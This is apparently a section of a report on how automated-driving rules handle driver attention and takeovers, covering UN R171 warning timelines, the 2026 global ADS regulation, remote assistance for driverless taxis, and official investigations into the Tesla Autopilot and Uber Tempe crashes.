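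Manufacturers define these limits themselves. They must also list any limits the system cannot detect, which could lead to silent failures, and explain to the approval authority why failing to detect them does not make the system unsafe.

The regulation is much more precise about inattentive drivers. Under its original 2024 text, the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h are:

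| Time since the driver looked away | Required response |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Request to look at the road |
| 8 s | Stronger request, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Instruction to take control immediately |
| 18 s | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 70 mph, a car travels about 560 metres in 18 seconds. The sequence is meant to regain the driver's attention, and it starts regardless of how well the policy is driving. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else, and warns that drivers supervise less as systems improve.

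Later amendments give the system more freedom. *UN R171* (2024), an entry on the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists an adopted amendment that permits system-initiated manoeuvres and lets some systems skip requests to hold the wheel. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a further draft and sent it on for a vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway objected that such systems might come too close to automated driving. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council calls the technology risky and says the new rules allow system-initiated manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads.

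Neither regulation's rules on takeover requests mention a policy's estimate of its own uncertainty. Both allow a manufacturer to use such an estimate to detect bad weather or another limit, but a car can meet the rules without measuring uncertainty.

### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law, and a parallel text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, which would let participating countries recognise each other's approvals.

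Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A proposed amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under Regulation 185 from the older regulation.

The new rules separate systems that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A system that needs one must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company. The summary gives no minimum warning time and does not mention uncertainty estimates. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs does not prescribe one safe state, and its examples range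 from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore present an uncertainty monitor as part of its safety case, but it would need evidence that the monitor works on that car's driving policy. Published research mostly doesn't provide this evidence.

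### Remote staff for driverless cars

A driverless taxi calls remote staff because it has no driver to take over. Waymo, which runs the largest American service, says its cars contact staff when a situation is ambiguous, for example when cones leave it unclear which lane is open. The staff see the camera views and answer a question or suggest a path. The car's software stays in control and can reject the suggestion. Waymo does not publish the score or threshold that prompts a call.

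The car can wait for remote staff to answer while it is stopped or moving slowly, but they cannot help it avoid a collision two seconds away. Draft UN guidance also mentions remote intervention when police or road-safety staff give instructions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*.

False alarms still take up staff time, which many cars share. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of traffic lights that were out. The company said its cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from staff. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. If ten staff each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute, so if 100 cars send requests at once, the last waits about five minutes. An uncertainty threshold that works on an ordinary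 day could overwhelm the staff when something unusual affects a whole city.

### Late warnings in official investigations

The clearest official findings on late handovers concern older systems built from separate modules. In 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles or other vehicles at crash scenes. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, leaving a driver who waited for the handover no time to stop. Where video was available, an attentive driver could have seen the scene an average of eight seconds before impact, which would have been enough time to stop.

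NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency sought to determine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Its first alert to the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, came 0.2 seconds before impact.

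The repeated changes showed uncertainty several seconds before the crash, but the software did not use them to request a takeover. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because it was worried about false alarms. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds.
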